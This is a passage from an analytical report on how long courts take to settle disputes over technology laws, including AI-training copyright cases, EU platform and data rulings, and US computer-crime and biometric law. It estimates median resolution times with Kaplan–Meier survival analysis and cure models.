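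Neither ruling has produced an appeals decision. *Bartz* settled, so the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's view of training, which had favoured Anthropic. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and the class covered more than 482,000 books, so Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum above $72 billion for the pirated copies. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The *Kadrey* plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the divergent rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

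### The first appeals ruling

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much older and simpler system. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and several passages graded by relevance. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross wanted to replace Westlaw and advertised against it.

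Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas left fair use to a jury in September 2023, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross (Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). He then allowed an early appeal. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026, holding that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of 2,243 of them was not fair.

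Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, because it used them only in training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges looked at the purpose of the training, which was to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross did not need the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions from some ten million free court opinions. The headnotes are largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross, but it was building a direct substitute for the product it had copied from.

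The judgment does not settle whether developers may train generative AI on copyrighted work. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system did not generate new text (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). A chatbot developer can argue that its product does far more than replace the books it was trained on. Authors can answer that some of its output still competes with their books, and that the Third Circuit did not excuse copying just because it took place during training.

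Ross's case took six years and four months from the complaint to the appeals ruling, more than twice the national median. Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, so the ruling came five years too late to help it. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, and intends to go on to the Supreme Court.

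A ruling on chatbots may come next from Manhattan. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein, including the 2023 suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

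In one brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that publishers already sell licences for AI training, so unlicensed training costs them income. It also relies on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that a use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair. Alsup and Chhabria ruled after that decision and still found training transformative. An appeal from Stein's ruling would go to the Second Circuit.

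*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed eight more AI suits that month. Under the coding rule, whether training generative models is fair use is still an open question. If the technology clock starts with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it stands at four years, about half the time the Betamax question took. No appeals court has yet ruled on a generative model, however.

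### Like Company v Google

The EU has a specific rule where the United States has fair use. Its 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", automated analysis to find patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. AI developers say training is text and data mining. Many publishers say legislators had analysis in mind, not systems that write competing text. The directive also gives press publishers a right over online uses of their articles by internet companies.

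The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 a regional court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice whether such an answer is covered by the publisher's rights, and whether training a model is. This is the Court's first case on generative AI. The Court heard the parties in March 2026, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November.

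Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advises the judges not to answer the questions about training. Nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, so those questions were hypothetical in this dispute. Szpunar still gives a partly provisional view on them. Szpunar treats training as involving copying, which a rights owner could in principle forbid, but appears to accept that the exception for text and data mining can cover it.

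Szpunar considers the questions about the chatbot's answers properly before the Court. When Gemini looks up a news article on the web to answer a user, it makes an online use of that article, and the publisher's right can apply. Whether it applies depends on what copies the system makes in the process and how much of the article reaches the user.

The judgment was still pending in early December 2026, 20 months after the reference. The GDPR references took 24 to 27 months, so a ruling in the first half of 2027 would be normal. Member states had to apply the directive from 7 June 2021, so the application clock for both rules stands at five years and five months, and the enactment clock at seven years and seven months.

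If the judges follow Szpunar, the ruling will clarify the publishers' right but not the exception that developers rely on for training, even though the AI Act already requires developers to respect copyright owners' reservations under that exception. Another national court would then have to refer the question, in a case where the developer had demonstrably trained on the claimant's work. At the pace of the GDPR references, the answer would come at least two years after that court sent the question.

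## Computer-crime, biometric, database and platform laws

Copyright disputes over new technology usually start when an owner with money at stake sues. Other technology laws rely on prosecutors, ordinary people with a right to sue, or the European Commission for enforcement, and the wait for a final ruling varies greatly depending on who enforces them.

### Computer crime

Federal prosecutors enforce the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and since 1994 people and companies that suffer a loss have also been able to sue under it. Employers often sued staff who had copied files before leaving for a competitor. The staff had permission to open the files, so the employers had to argue that using them for a disloyal purpose fell under the Act's phrase "exceeds authorized access".

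By 2010 the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had accepted some version of that argument. The Fourth and Ninth rejected it in 2012, and the Second and Sixth later did the same. An employee who broke a workplace computer policy could therefore be committing a federal crime in Atlanta but not in San Francisco. The government chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review its 2012 loss in the Ninth Circuit, and the employer that lost in the Fourth Circuit dropped its petition.

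In 2015 an acquaintance working with the FBI offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren had access to the database, but only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the Eleventh Circuit followed its 2010 precedent and upheld the conviction.

The argument in the Supreme Court was largely about the word "so" in the statute's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as "in those circumstances", which would cover Van Buren because he was not entitled to search the database for a bribe. Van Buren argued that the word referred only to the method, which in his case was a computer he had permission to use. On his reading, a person who is allowed to look up a record for one reason does not break this law by looking it up for another.

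Six justices agreed with Van Buren on 3 June 2021. A person now violates this part of the act only by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the government's reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount" of everyday computer use, such as reading the news on a work computer against company policy. Justice Clarence Thomas compared Van Buren to a valet who has permission to park a customer's car but takes it for a joyride.

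The decision was the Court's first serious look at the statute, according to Mann in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*. In a footnote, the majority left open whether a contract or a website's terms of use can put data off limits, as a password clearly does. That question matters to companies that collect data from websites automatically, and it is still open after 40 years.

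### Fingerprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act took effect on 3 October 2008, the day it became law. A company must tell people in writing and get their written consent before it collects their fingerprints or face scans. Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, but very few people did so before 2015.

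Stacy Rosenbach sued the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without her consent. She did not claim that anyone had misused the print. Six Flags argued that a person is aggrieved only if the violation causes some further harm. One Illinois appeals court agreed in December 2017, and another disagreed nine months later. The Illinois Supreme Court settled the conflict about four months after that, on 25 January 2019. It held unanimously that plaintiffs need not show actual harm, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Supreme Court Holds No Showing of Actual Harm Needed* reports.

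Latrina Cothron worked at a White Castle restaurant where she scanned her fingerprint to use the computer system, and each scan went to an outside company for checking. She sued in 2018. White Castle argued that she had one claim, which arose the first time it scanned her finger after the law took effect in 2008, so she had sued too late. Cothron argued that every scan without consent was a new violation.

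Her case was in federal court, and the Seventh Circuit asked the Illinois Supreme Court what the law meant instead of predicting its answer. Many US states let federal judges send such questions to the state's top court, much as national judges in the EU make preliminary references. The Seventh Circuit sent its question in December 2021, and the Illinois Supreme Court answered on 17 February 2023, just under 14 months later.

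The Illinois Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a claim under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) arises with every scan and every transmission (Layden and Kastanek, *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That A BIPA Claim Accrues With Each Scan*, 2023). White Castle had estimated that this could cost it up to $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the figure but said the statute's wording required the result, according to Jaworski and Herman's *Each Scan an Accrual*. It also thought that trial judges could award less than the full amount, and it invited the legislature to reconsider the policy.

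The legislature did so within 18 months, with an amendment signed on 2 August 2024 that limits each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. That is much faster than Congress usually reacts to an unwelcome ruling, probably in part because a hamburger chain faced $17 billion in potential damages. In November 2024 two federal judges in Chicago disagreed over whether the limit also applies to lawsuits that were already pending.

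These rulings came more than ten and more than fourteen years after enactment, but the law went almost unused for nearly seven of those years. The first final ruling came less than four years after plaintiffs began suing in large numbers. As under the autodialer law, each claimant could recover a fixed sum without proving a loss, so lawyers had good reason to bring class actions on behalf of whole workforces.

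### Two older EU directives

EU directives set the results that member states' own laws must achieve. The people affected sue in national courts, which refer disputes over the EU wording to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling.

The Database Directive, adopted on 11 March 1996, gives the maker of a database a special right against copying if the maker invested substantially in "obtaining, verification or presentation" of the contents. The British Horseracing Board spent about £4 million a year on a database of races, horses and riders. The bookmaker William Hill put some of that information on its betting website. The board argued that money spent on drawing up the lists of runners counted as investment in obtaining the contents. William Hill argued that the board had created that information itself while organising races, and that creating data is different from obtaining it.

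The British Horseracing Board won its database-right case against William Hill in the English High Court in 2001. The Court of Appeal referred the dispute to the Court of Justice in May 2002, and on 9 November 2004 that court agreed with William Hill, holding that the investment required for protection must go into finding and collecting existing material. It applied the same reasoning that day in three cases from Finland, Sweden and Greece over football fixture lists.

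The E-Commerce Directive of 8 June 2000 protects "hosting" services, which store information for their users, from liability for illegal material they do not know about. Louis Vuitton sued Google in France because advertisers selling imitation goods had paid for their links to appear when people searched for its trade marks. Louis Vuitton saw Google as an advertising business that sold the keywords and arranged the results, while Google saw itself as a host that stored advertisers' text and displayed it automatically.

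France's highest civil court referred the question in May 2008. On 23 March 2010 the Court of Justice held that the exemption applies if the service's role is neutral, meaning "merely technical, automatic and passive". A service does not lose the exemption merely because it charges for advertisements. The Court left the French judges to apply the test to Google.

The Court took 29 months to decide the database reference and 22 months to decide Google's. Most of the delay came before the references were made, as it did under the GDPR. The Database Directive had applied for more than four years before the reference, and the E-Commerce Directive for more than six.

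Disputes over the neutrality test have continued because platforms now do far more with their users' posts than store them. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes three rulings in eight months that narrowed the exemption. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court held that a host cannot use the exemption to escape its GDPR duties. On 16 June 2026, in a judgment on online pornography and a driving app called Coyote, it held that a service can lose the exemption if its algorithms determine which user information it broadcasts. A month later, it denied Google the exemption for YouTube channels whose content Google had examined before agreeing to share revenue with them.

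The June ruling came 26 years after the directive was adopted. It addresses much the same problem as the American dispute over Section 230 and recommendations, which is still open. *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (FitzGerald, 2026) argues that the judges gutted the EU's equivalent of Section 230 without properly explaining why, and *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (Schmon, 2026) warns of collateral damage to free expression. "Gutted" probably overstates the effect on services that only store files, but few large social networks could now be confident of passing the test.

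The hosting rule has been part of the Digital Services Act since February 2024, largely unchanged. Baneke and colleagues point out that it conflicts with the act's requirement that the largest platforms examine and reduce the risks their services create. A platform that does this thoroughly looks less passive, so it may be less likely to qualify for the exemption.

### Challenges to the Commission

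The Digital Markets Act, adopted on 14 September 2022, limits what the largest digital companies ("gatekeepers") can do to the businesses and consumers that depend on them. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its size and user numbers pass set thresholds. The company can avoid this designation by presenting arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption, but legislators did not say how strong those arguments must be.

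On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds, but argued that its market value came mainly from China and that TikTok was a newcomer whose users also used rival apps. It said that doubts about the presumption were enough to require the Commission to open a full market investigation, but the Commission wanted much stronger evidence. The dispute mattered because every company that got such an investigation avoided designation for the service concerned, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*.

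ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked for the expedited procedure. The General Court heard the parties on 29 April 2024 and dismissed the action on 17 July, eight months after the filing. It held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. ByteDance had not done so, partly because TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. This first ruling came 22 months after enactment and 14 months after the act began to apply in May 2023.

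Meta and Apple, also designated on 5 September 2023, sued in November and waited about 31 and 32 months for rulings, roughly four times as long as ByteDance. On 3 June 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's designation for its Marketplace service but not for Messenger. Five weeks later, it rejected Apple's challenges over the App Store and the iPhone's operating system. In September 2026, it also dismissed a suit by Opera, a browser company that wanted the Commission to designate Microsoft's Edge browser, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*.

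ByteDance appealed the fast ruling on 26 September 2024, and the Court of Justice did not hear the case until 12 May 2026. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi recommended dismissing the appeal, in an opinion limited to part of the case. He would keep the "high degree of plausibility" test, but said the Commission must open an investigation if a company meets it.

Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objects that this standard does not come from competition law, where the authority has to prove its case. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase only in the ByteDance ruling itself. Defenders of the standard can answer that legislators chose presumptions to relieve the Commission of that burden of proof.

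The appeal was still pending in late 2026, after 26 months. Finished appeals took about 15 months on average. If the Court rules in the first half of 2027, the wait will be about four years from when the law began to apply. That is about a year less than for the compensation and advertising disputes under the GDPR, a much smaller gain than might be expected from the eight-month ruling.

The Digital Services Act, adopted on 19 October 2022, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando as one of these platforms on 25 April 2023. Zalando sells its own clothes and also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It argued that about 30 million people used that part of the business, an estimate based on the outside sellers' share of sales. The Commission counted everyone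 who visited the site, more than 83 million people.

Zalando sued in June 2023 to challenge its designation. On 3 September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products. A shop that could identify those visitors might get a different result. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025. Amazon also lost a challenge to its designation and appealed, and the Commission cross-appealed, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

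Stripchat, a pornography site, lost a similar case on 14 October 2026, although the Commission had already withdrawn its designation. The General Court held that the company still had an interest in a ruling (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026), whereas a US federal court might have dismissed the case as moot.

These judgments are mostly about which companies and services the platform laws cover. They give designated companies little guidance on the vaguer duties that follow, such as reducing "systemic risks". Peers also notes that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the Digital Services Act. If they can, disputes over those duties could also reach the Court of Justice through national courts.

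| Disputed provision | Code | Counted to | Enactment clock | Application clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime: access for a forbidden purpose | Settled | 3 June 2021 | 34 years 7 months | Same |
| Computer crime: limits set only by contract or policy | Still open | Dec 2026 | 40 years 1 month | Same |
| Illinois biometrics: who is "aggrieved" | Settled | 25 Jan 2019 | 10 years 3 months | Same |
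| Illinois biometrics: when claims arise | Settled | 17 Feb 2023 | 14 years 4 months | Same |
| Database Directive: investment in creating data | Settled | 9 Nov 2004 | 8 years 7 months | 6 years 10 months |
| E-Commerce Directive: when a host is neutral | Settled | 23 Mar 2010 | 9 years 9 months | 8 years 2 months |
| Digital Markets Act: rebutting the presumption | Still open | Dec 2026 | 4 years 2 months | 3 years 7 months |
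| Digital Services Act: counting a mixed shop's users | Still open | Dec 2026 | 4 years 1 month | 4 years 0 months |

(The rules on designating large platforms began to apply on 16 November 2022, before most of the Digital Services Act.)

### TikTok's ownership

President Joe Biden signed the law on TikTok's ownership on 24 April 2024. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the app's US business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies could no longer support the app. TikTok and a group of its users sued in the D.C. Circuit within weeks. They argued that Congress was suppressing speech because it feared what the app might show people. The government argued that the law dealt with foreign control of the app, and that China could use TikTok to collect data on the app's 170 million American users.

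The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 18 December, heard argument on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later, without a dissent. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found the concern about data collection enough to justify the law. The ban's approaching start date gave them an unusually strong reason to hurry. They ruled eight months and 24 days after enactment and two days before the ban took effect, so the application clock had not started.

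The 2025 case was about whether the TikTok law was valid, so the justices did not need to settle how complete a sale has to be. Congress had allowed TikTok to stay if the president determined that a foreign adversary no longer controlled it and that the US business had no "operational relationship" with its former owner, including cooperation over the recommendation algorithm. President Donald Trump postponed enforcement several times and then approved a deal, completed in January 2026, that left ByteDance with just under 20 percent of the new company. The new company planned to retrain ByteDance's algorithm on American users' data. The 2025 judgment does not help decide whether that counts as cooperation.

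## The base rate and how to compute it

The US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in under nine months but took more than 34 years to decide what "exceeds authorized access" means. Cases vary so much that anyone can find a precedent for either a fast or a slow ruling on a new law. A base rate, meaning how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases, is a safer guide, as long as it also counts the disputes that no court has settled.

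The table lists 34 disputes over what a technology law means, counted to 5 December 2026. It leaves out three rulings on whether a law was valid, which took 16 months (online indecency), two and a half years (library filters) and under nine months (TikTok). The indecency dispute still has a row, as an overtaken case, because the Supreme Court struck down the provision without defining "indecent".

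For EU references, the "first ruling" column gives the date a national court sent its question to the Court of Justice. For direct actions, it gives the date of the General Court's judgment, and for American laws, the date of the first appeals ruling. A dash means no such step is on record.

| Route | Disputed provision | Adopted | Binding from | First ruling or reference | Final ruling or code | Enactment clock | Application clock |
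|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reference | GDPR: pre-ticked consent | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Oct 2017 | Oct 2019 | 3y 5m | 1y 4m |
| EU reference | GDPR: safeguards for transfers | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | May 2018 | July 2020 | 4y 2m | 2y 1m |
| EU reference | GDPR: threshold for damages | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Apr 2021 | May 2023 | 7y 0m | 4y 11m |
| EU reference | GDPR: legal ground for personalised ads | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Mar 2021 | July 2023 | 7y 2m | 5y 1m |
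| EU reference | GDPR: fault and fines | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Dec 2021 | Dec 2023 | 7y 7m | 5y 6m |
| EU reference | GDPR: automated decisions | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Oct 2021 | Dec 2023 | 7y 7m | 5y 6m |
| EU reference | GDPR: consent or pay | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | – | Open | 10y 7m | 8y 6m |
| EU reference | GDPR: legitimate interests and AI training | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | – | Open | 10y 7m | 8y 6m |
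| EU reference | Database Directive: investment in creating data | Mar 1996 | Jan 1998 | May 2002 | Nov 2004 | 8y 7m | 6y 10m |
| EU reference | E-Commerce Directive: neutral hosts | June 2000 | Jan 2002 | May 2008 | Mar 2010 | 9y 9m | 8y 2m |
| EU reference | E-Commerce Directive: hosts that select by algorithm | June 2000 | Jan 2002 | 2024 | June 2026 | 26y 0m | 24y 4m |
| EU reference | Copyright directive: data mining and AI training | Apr 2019 | June 2021 | Apr 2025 | Open | 7y 7m | 5y 5m |
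| EU reference | Copyright directive: chatbots and news articles | Apr 2019 | June 2021 | Apr 2025 | Open | 7y 7m | 5y 5m |
| EU direct action | GDPR: pseudonymised data | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Apr 2023 | Sept 2025 | 9y 4m | 7y 3m |
| EU direct action | Digital Markets Act: rebutting the presumption | Sept 2022 | May 2023 | July 2024 | Open | 4y 2m | 3y 7m |
| EU direct action | Digital Services Act: counting a mixed shop's users | Oct 2022 | Nov 2022 | Sept 2025 | Open | 4y 1m | 4y 0m |
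| US federal | Telecommunications Act: broadband | Feb 1996 | Feb 1996 | 2000 | Open | 30y 9m | 30y 9m |
| US federal | Telecommunications Act: FCC power over pricing | Feb 1996 | Feb 1996 | July 1997 | Jan 1999 | 2y 11m | 2y 11m |
| US federal | Telecommunications Act: online indecency | Feb 1996 | Feb 1996 | – | Overtaken, June 1997 | 1y 4m | 1y 4m |
| US federal | Section 230: liability after a complaint | Feb 1996 | Feb 1996 | Nov 1997 | Partly settled | 30y 9m | 30y 9m |
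| US federal | Section 230: recommendations and design | Feb 1996 | Feb 1996 | 2019 | Open | 30y 9m | 30y 9m |
| US federal | Telephone Consumer Protection Act: autodialer | Dec 1991 | Dec 1992 | 2018 | Apr 2021 | 29y 3m | 28y 3m |
| US federal | Copyright Act: home taping | Oct 1976 | Jan 1978 | 1981 | Jan 1984 | 7y 2m | 6y 0m |
| US federal | Copyright Act: streaming from individual antennas | Oct 1976 | Jan 1978 | 2013 | June 2014 | 37y 8m | 36y 5m |
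| US federal | Copyright Act: fair use of software interfaces | Oct 1976 | Jan 1978 | 2018 | Apr 2021 | 44y 5m | 43y 3m |
| US federal | Copyright Act: protection of software interfaces | Oct 1976 | Jan 1978 | 1995 | Open | 50y 1m | 48y 11m |
| US federal | Copyright Act: training generative AI | Oct 1976 | Jan 1978 | – | Open | 50y 1m | 48y 11m |
| US federal | DMCA: red-flag knowledge | Oct 1998 | Oct 1998 | 2012 | Partly settled | 28y 1m | 28y 1m |
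| US federal | DMCA: fair use and takedown notices | Oct 1998 | Oct 1998 | 2015 | Open | 28y 1m | 28y 1m |
| US federal | DMCA: repeat infringers | Oct 1998 | Oct 1998 | 2016 | Partly settled | 28y 1m | 28y 1m |
| US federal | Computer crime: forbidden purpose | Oct 1986 | Oct 1986 | By 2010 | June 2021 | 34y 7m | 34y 7m |
| US federal | Computer crime: limits set by contract | Oct 1986 | Oct 1986 | By 2010 | Open | 40y 1m | 40y 1m |
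| State | Illinois biometrics: who is "aggrieved" | Oct 2008 | Oct 2008 | Dec 2017 | Jan 2019 | 10y 3m | 10y 3m |
| State | Illinois biometrics: when claims arise | Oct 2008 | Oct 2008 | Dec 2021 | Feb 2023 | 14y 4m | 14y 4m |

### Why the settled cases mislead

The simplest estimate of the typical delay is the median of the 18 settled disputes, which is seven years on the application clock.

The other 16 disputes were still open when the count stopped in December 2026, and had already lasted a median of 28 years and one month. Leaving them out removes most of the slowest cases and makes courts look four times faster than they are. Treating them as if they ended that month is also wrong, because we know only their minimum duration.

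Medical researchers have the same problem whenever a study ends with some patients still alive. In an Edinburgh study of 825 women with ovarian cancer, 550 had died when the data ended, and the researchers knew only a minimum survival time for the rest. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses that study to explain the standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed and then drops it from the calculation.

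Applied to laws, S(t) is the estimated share of disputes still unsettled at time t:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every date of resolution up to t

Here d is the number of disputes settled on that date, and n is the number that were still unsettled and under observation just before it. The 13 EU references work out like this on the application clock:

| Time since the provision began to bind | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
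|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1y 4m | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 92% |
| 2y 1m | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 4y 11m | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 77% |
| 5y 1m | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 69% |
| 5y 6m | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 49% |
| 6y 10m | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 40% |
| 8y 2m | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 30% |
| 24y 4m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The consent ruling settled one of the 13 disputes, leaving 12/13, or 92 percent, unsettled. The ruling on transfers settled one of the remaining 12, which lowers the unsettled share to 92 percent times 11/12, or 85 percent. After two more rulings, nine disputes, or 69 percent, remain unsettled.

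Then the two open questions under the copyright directive drop out, because they are only five years and five months old and their later outcome is unknown. S(t) stays at 69 percent, but n falls from nine to seven. The two rulings of December 2023 settled two of the remaining seven disputes, which lowers S(t) to 69 percent times 5/7, or 49 percent. This is the first time S(t) falls below one half, so the median is five years and six months.

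### The four routes

The same calculation for all 34 disputes gives a median of 28 years and three months, compared with seven years for the settled ones alone. Neither number is much use to a firm because the routes differ so much.

| Route | Disputes | Settled | Median, application clock | Median, enactment clock | Settled within 5 years | Settled within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
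| EU references | 13 | 9 | 5y 6m | 8y 7m | 23% | 70% |
| EU direct actions | 3 | 1 | 7y 3m | 9y 4m | 0% | – |
| US federal law | 16 | 6 | 43y 3m | 44y 5m | 7% | 13% |
| State law | 2 | 2 | 10y 3m to 14y 4m | Same | 0% | 0% |

(The last two columns use the application clock.)

The figure for direct actions comes from the date of a single ruling, on pseudonymised data. The state figures come from a single Illinois law that hardly anyone used for its first seven years. Only the EU references support a median worth quoting, and even that median is uncertain.

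For US federal law, the share of disputes settled within a given number of years is more informative than the median. On these figures, 87 percent of disputes are still unsettled ten years after the provision starts to bind. The median for settled American cases alone is 31 years and five months, so leaving out the unsettled cases understates the median by about 12 years.

The median suits this kind of data better than the mean, because a few very long cases pull the mean up. *Priority Queuing on the Docket* (Mukherjee and Whalen, 2018) found this pattern in 24,607 case records from the US Supreme Court and in smaller sets from the top courts of Canada and Massachusetts. Each court finished the vast majority of cases fairly quickly and took extremely long over a few.

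The US Supreme Court was the fastest of the three courts, but US federal law is the slowest route in the table. Mukherjee and Whalen start counting when a case reaches the court, so their figures leave out the long American waits, which come before that point or happen because the justices refuse to hear the case.

### Questions that nobody ever settles

Kaplan–Meier only describes what happened during the period observed. It can't tell whether an old open dispute is slow or permanent. Medicine has a model for that too. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace it to work on cancer survival by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. It divides patients into those who are cured, and will never relapse or die of the disease, and those who eventually will. For legal disputes the simplest version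 is:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)e^(−λt)

π is the share of disputes that no court will ever settle, and λ is the yearly rate at which courts settle the rest. As t grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and S(t) levels off at π.

The model applies best to circuit splits. The Supreme Court resolved 32 percent of the splits that Beim and Rader followed, so π, the share never resolved, is 68 percent if the Court never resolves any of the others. They found that resolution comes within three years or not at all. Setting λ, the yearly rate of resolution, at 1 fits that finding, because 95 percent of the resolvable splits are then settled within three years. Under these values, 80 percent of splits are still open after one year, 72 percent after two and 70 percent after three. A split still open after three years would have about a 2 percent chance of ever being resolved.

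That is almost certainly too pessimistic. *Twelve Sisters* (Shauku 2018) covers 151 conflicts in labour, securities, employment discrimination and search-and-seizure law that were active between 1998 and 2010. By the end of 2015, 46 had ended. The Supreme Court had resolved 39, the circuits had come to agree on six, and Congress had rewritten the statute in one. The 30 percent share is close to Beim and Rader's, but the timing is very different. Half of the 46 conflicts took six years or more to end, and a third took at least ten.

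By those counts, roughly 18 percent of the conflicts that reached their sixth year eventually ended. The 105 unresolved conflicts had lasted 20 years on average, and one labour-law conflict dated from 1962.

The two studies sampled splits differently. Beim and Rader took new splits and could follow the later ones for only a few years, so they were bound to miss late resolutions. Shauku took every conflict that judges mentioned during a 13-year window, and such a sample is far more likely to include a conflict lasting 30 years than one lasting 18 months. The true figure for an old split is probably between 2 and 18 percent.

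Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that a study that ends too early also tends to overestimate π, the cured share, because patients who would have relapsed later look cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes cured patients and those who will relapse later as "observationally indistinguishable" in such a study.

The effect can be large. If resolvable splits have a half-life of six years, as the conflicts in Shauku's study suggest, and Beim and Rader could follow a typical split for eight years, 60 percent of the resolvable splits would be resolved by then. The 32 percent of all splits that were observed to be resolved would then imply that 52 percent are resolvable, so π would be 48 percent instead of 68. These assumptions fit Beim and Rader's timing badly, since they imply that only 15 percent of splits are resolved after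 three years. A fair range for π is about one half to two thirds, and the Court's shrinking caseload is a reason to favor the upper end.

Some disputes stop causing trouble without ever being settled. Shauku describes how the law professor Arthur Hellman followed up on 201 conflicts that the Supreme Court had declined to review around 1990. By 1998, courts or Congress had ended 62 of them, and another 63 had "died a natural death" because the issue had disappeared or the circuits no longer disagreed.

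The one-third rate also applies only to disputes that become circuit splits. Of the six American federal disputes in the table that the Supreme Court settled, only the autodialer and computer-crime cases involved a split. In the other four (telephone pricing, home taping, Aereo's antennas and software interfaces), the justices took the case after a single appeals court had ruled. The Court can take a dispute without a split when enough money or public interest is at stake.

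For EU references, π should be close to zero once a question reaches the Court of Justice, because the Court must answer every admissible question that the parties don't drop. The risk is that no national court refers the question.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The table over-represents famous cases. Histories of technology law tend to include disputes that reached a top court or became notorious for dragging on, so they miss quieter disputes, both short and long. The DPcuria database lists 69 data-protection rulings by the Court of Justice from 2022 to 2024, and only four are in the table. Most of the rest answered narrower questions, and nobody has timed them in the same way. Beim and Rader's splits are closer to a random sample, so their one-third is a better base rate for American disputes in general than the table's six out of 16.

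Choosing which provisions count is also a judgment. The table omits the 1996 rule on when a rival telephone company is "impaired" because that dispute was as much about a series of FCC rules as about the word. Adding it as an open case would leave the American median unchanged. The EU median is more sensitive to the choice. National courts referred the consent and data-transfer questions before the GDPR began to apply, so both got a head start. Without them, the median rises from five years and six months to six years and 10 months. Using only the GDPR references gives between five years and one month and five years and six months.

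The sample is so small that the median can change without any new ruling. If the two copyright questions are still open on 20 December 2026, they will be older than the GDPR disputes were when the Court settled them in December 2023. They will then count in n at that step, S(t) will fall only to 54 percent, and the median will jump to six years and 10 months. The standard margin of error for the share unsettled at five years and six months runs from about 20 to 79 percent. For EU references, "five to seven years from application" is about as precise as an estimate should be.

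Even that margin is too narrow, because the method assumes that the cases are independent, and eight of the 13 references concern the GDPR, share a start date and passed through the same few national court systems. Clark and colleagues also require that dropping a case carry no information about its prospects. Dropping a case because its law was amended or struck down would violate this condition, since legislators and litigants target the provisions that hurt most. Only the indecency dispute left the table that way, so the effect is small so far.

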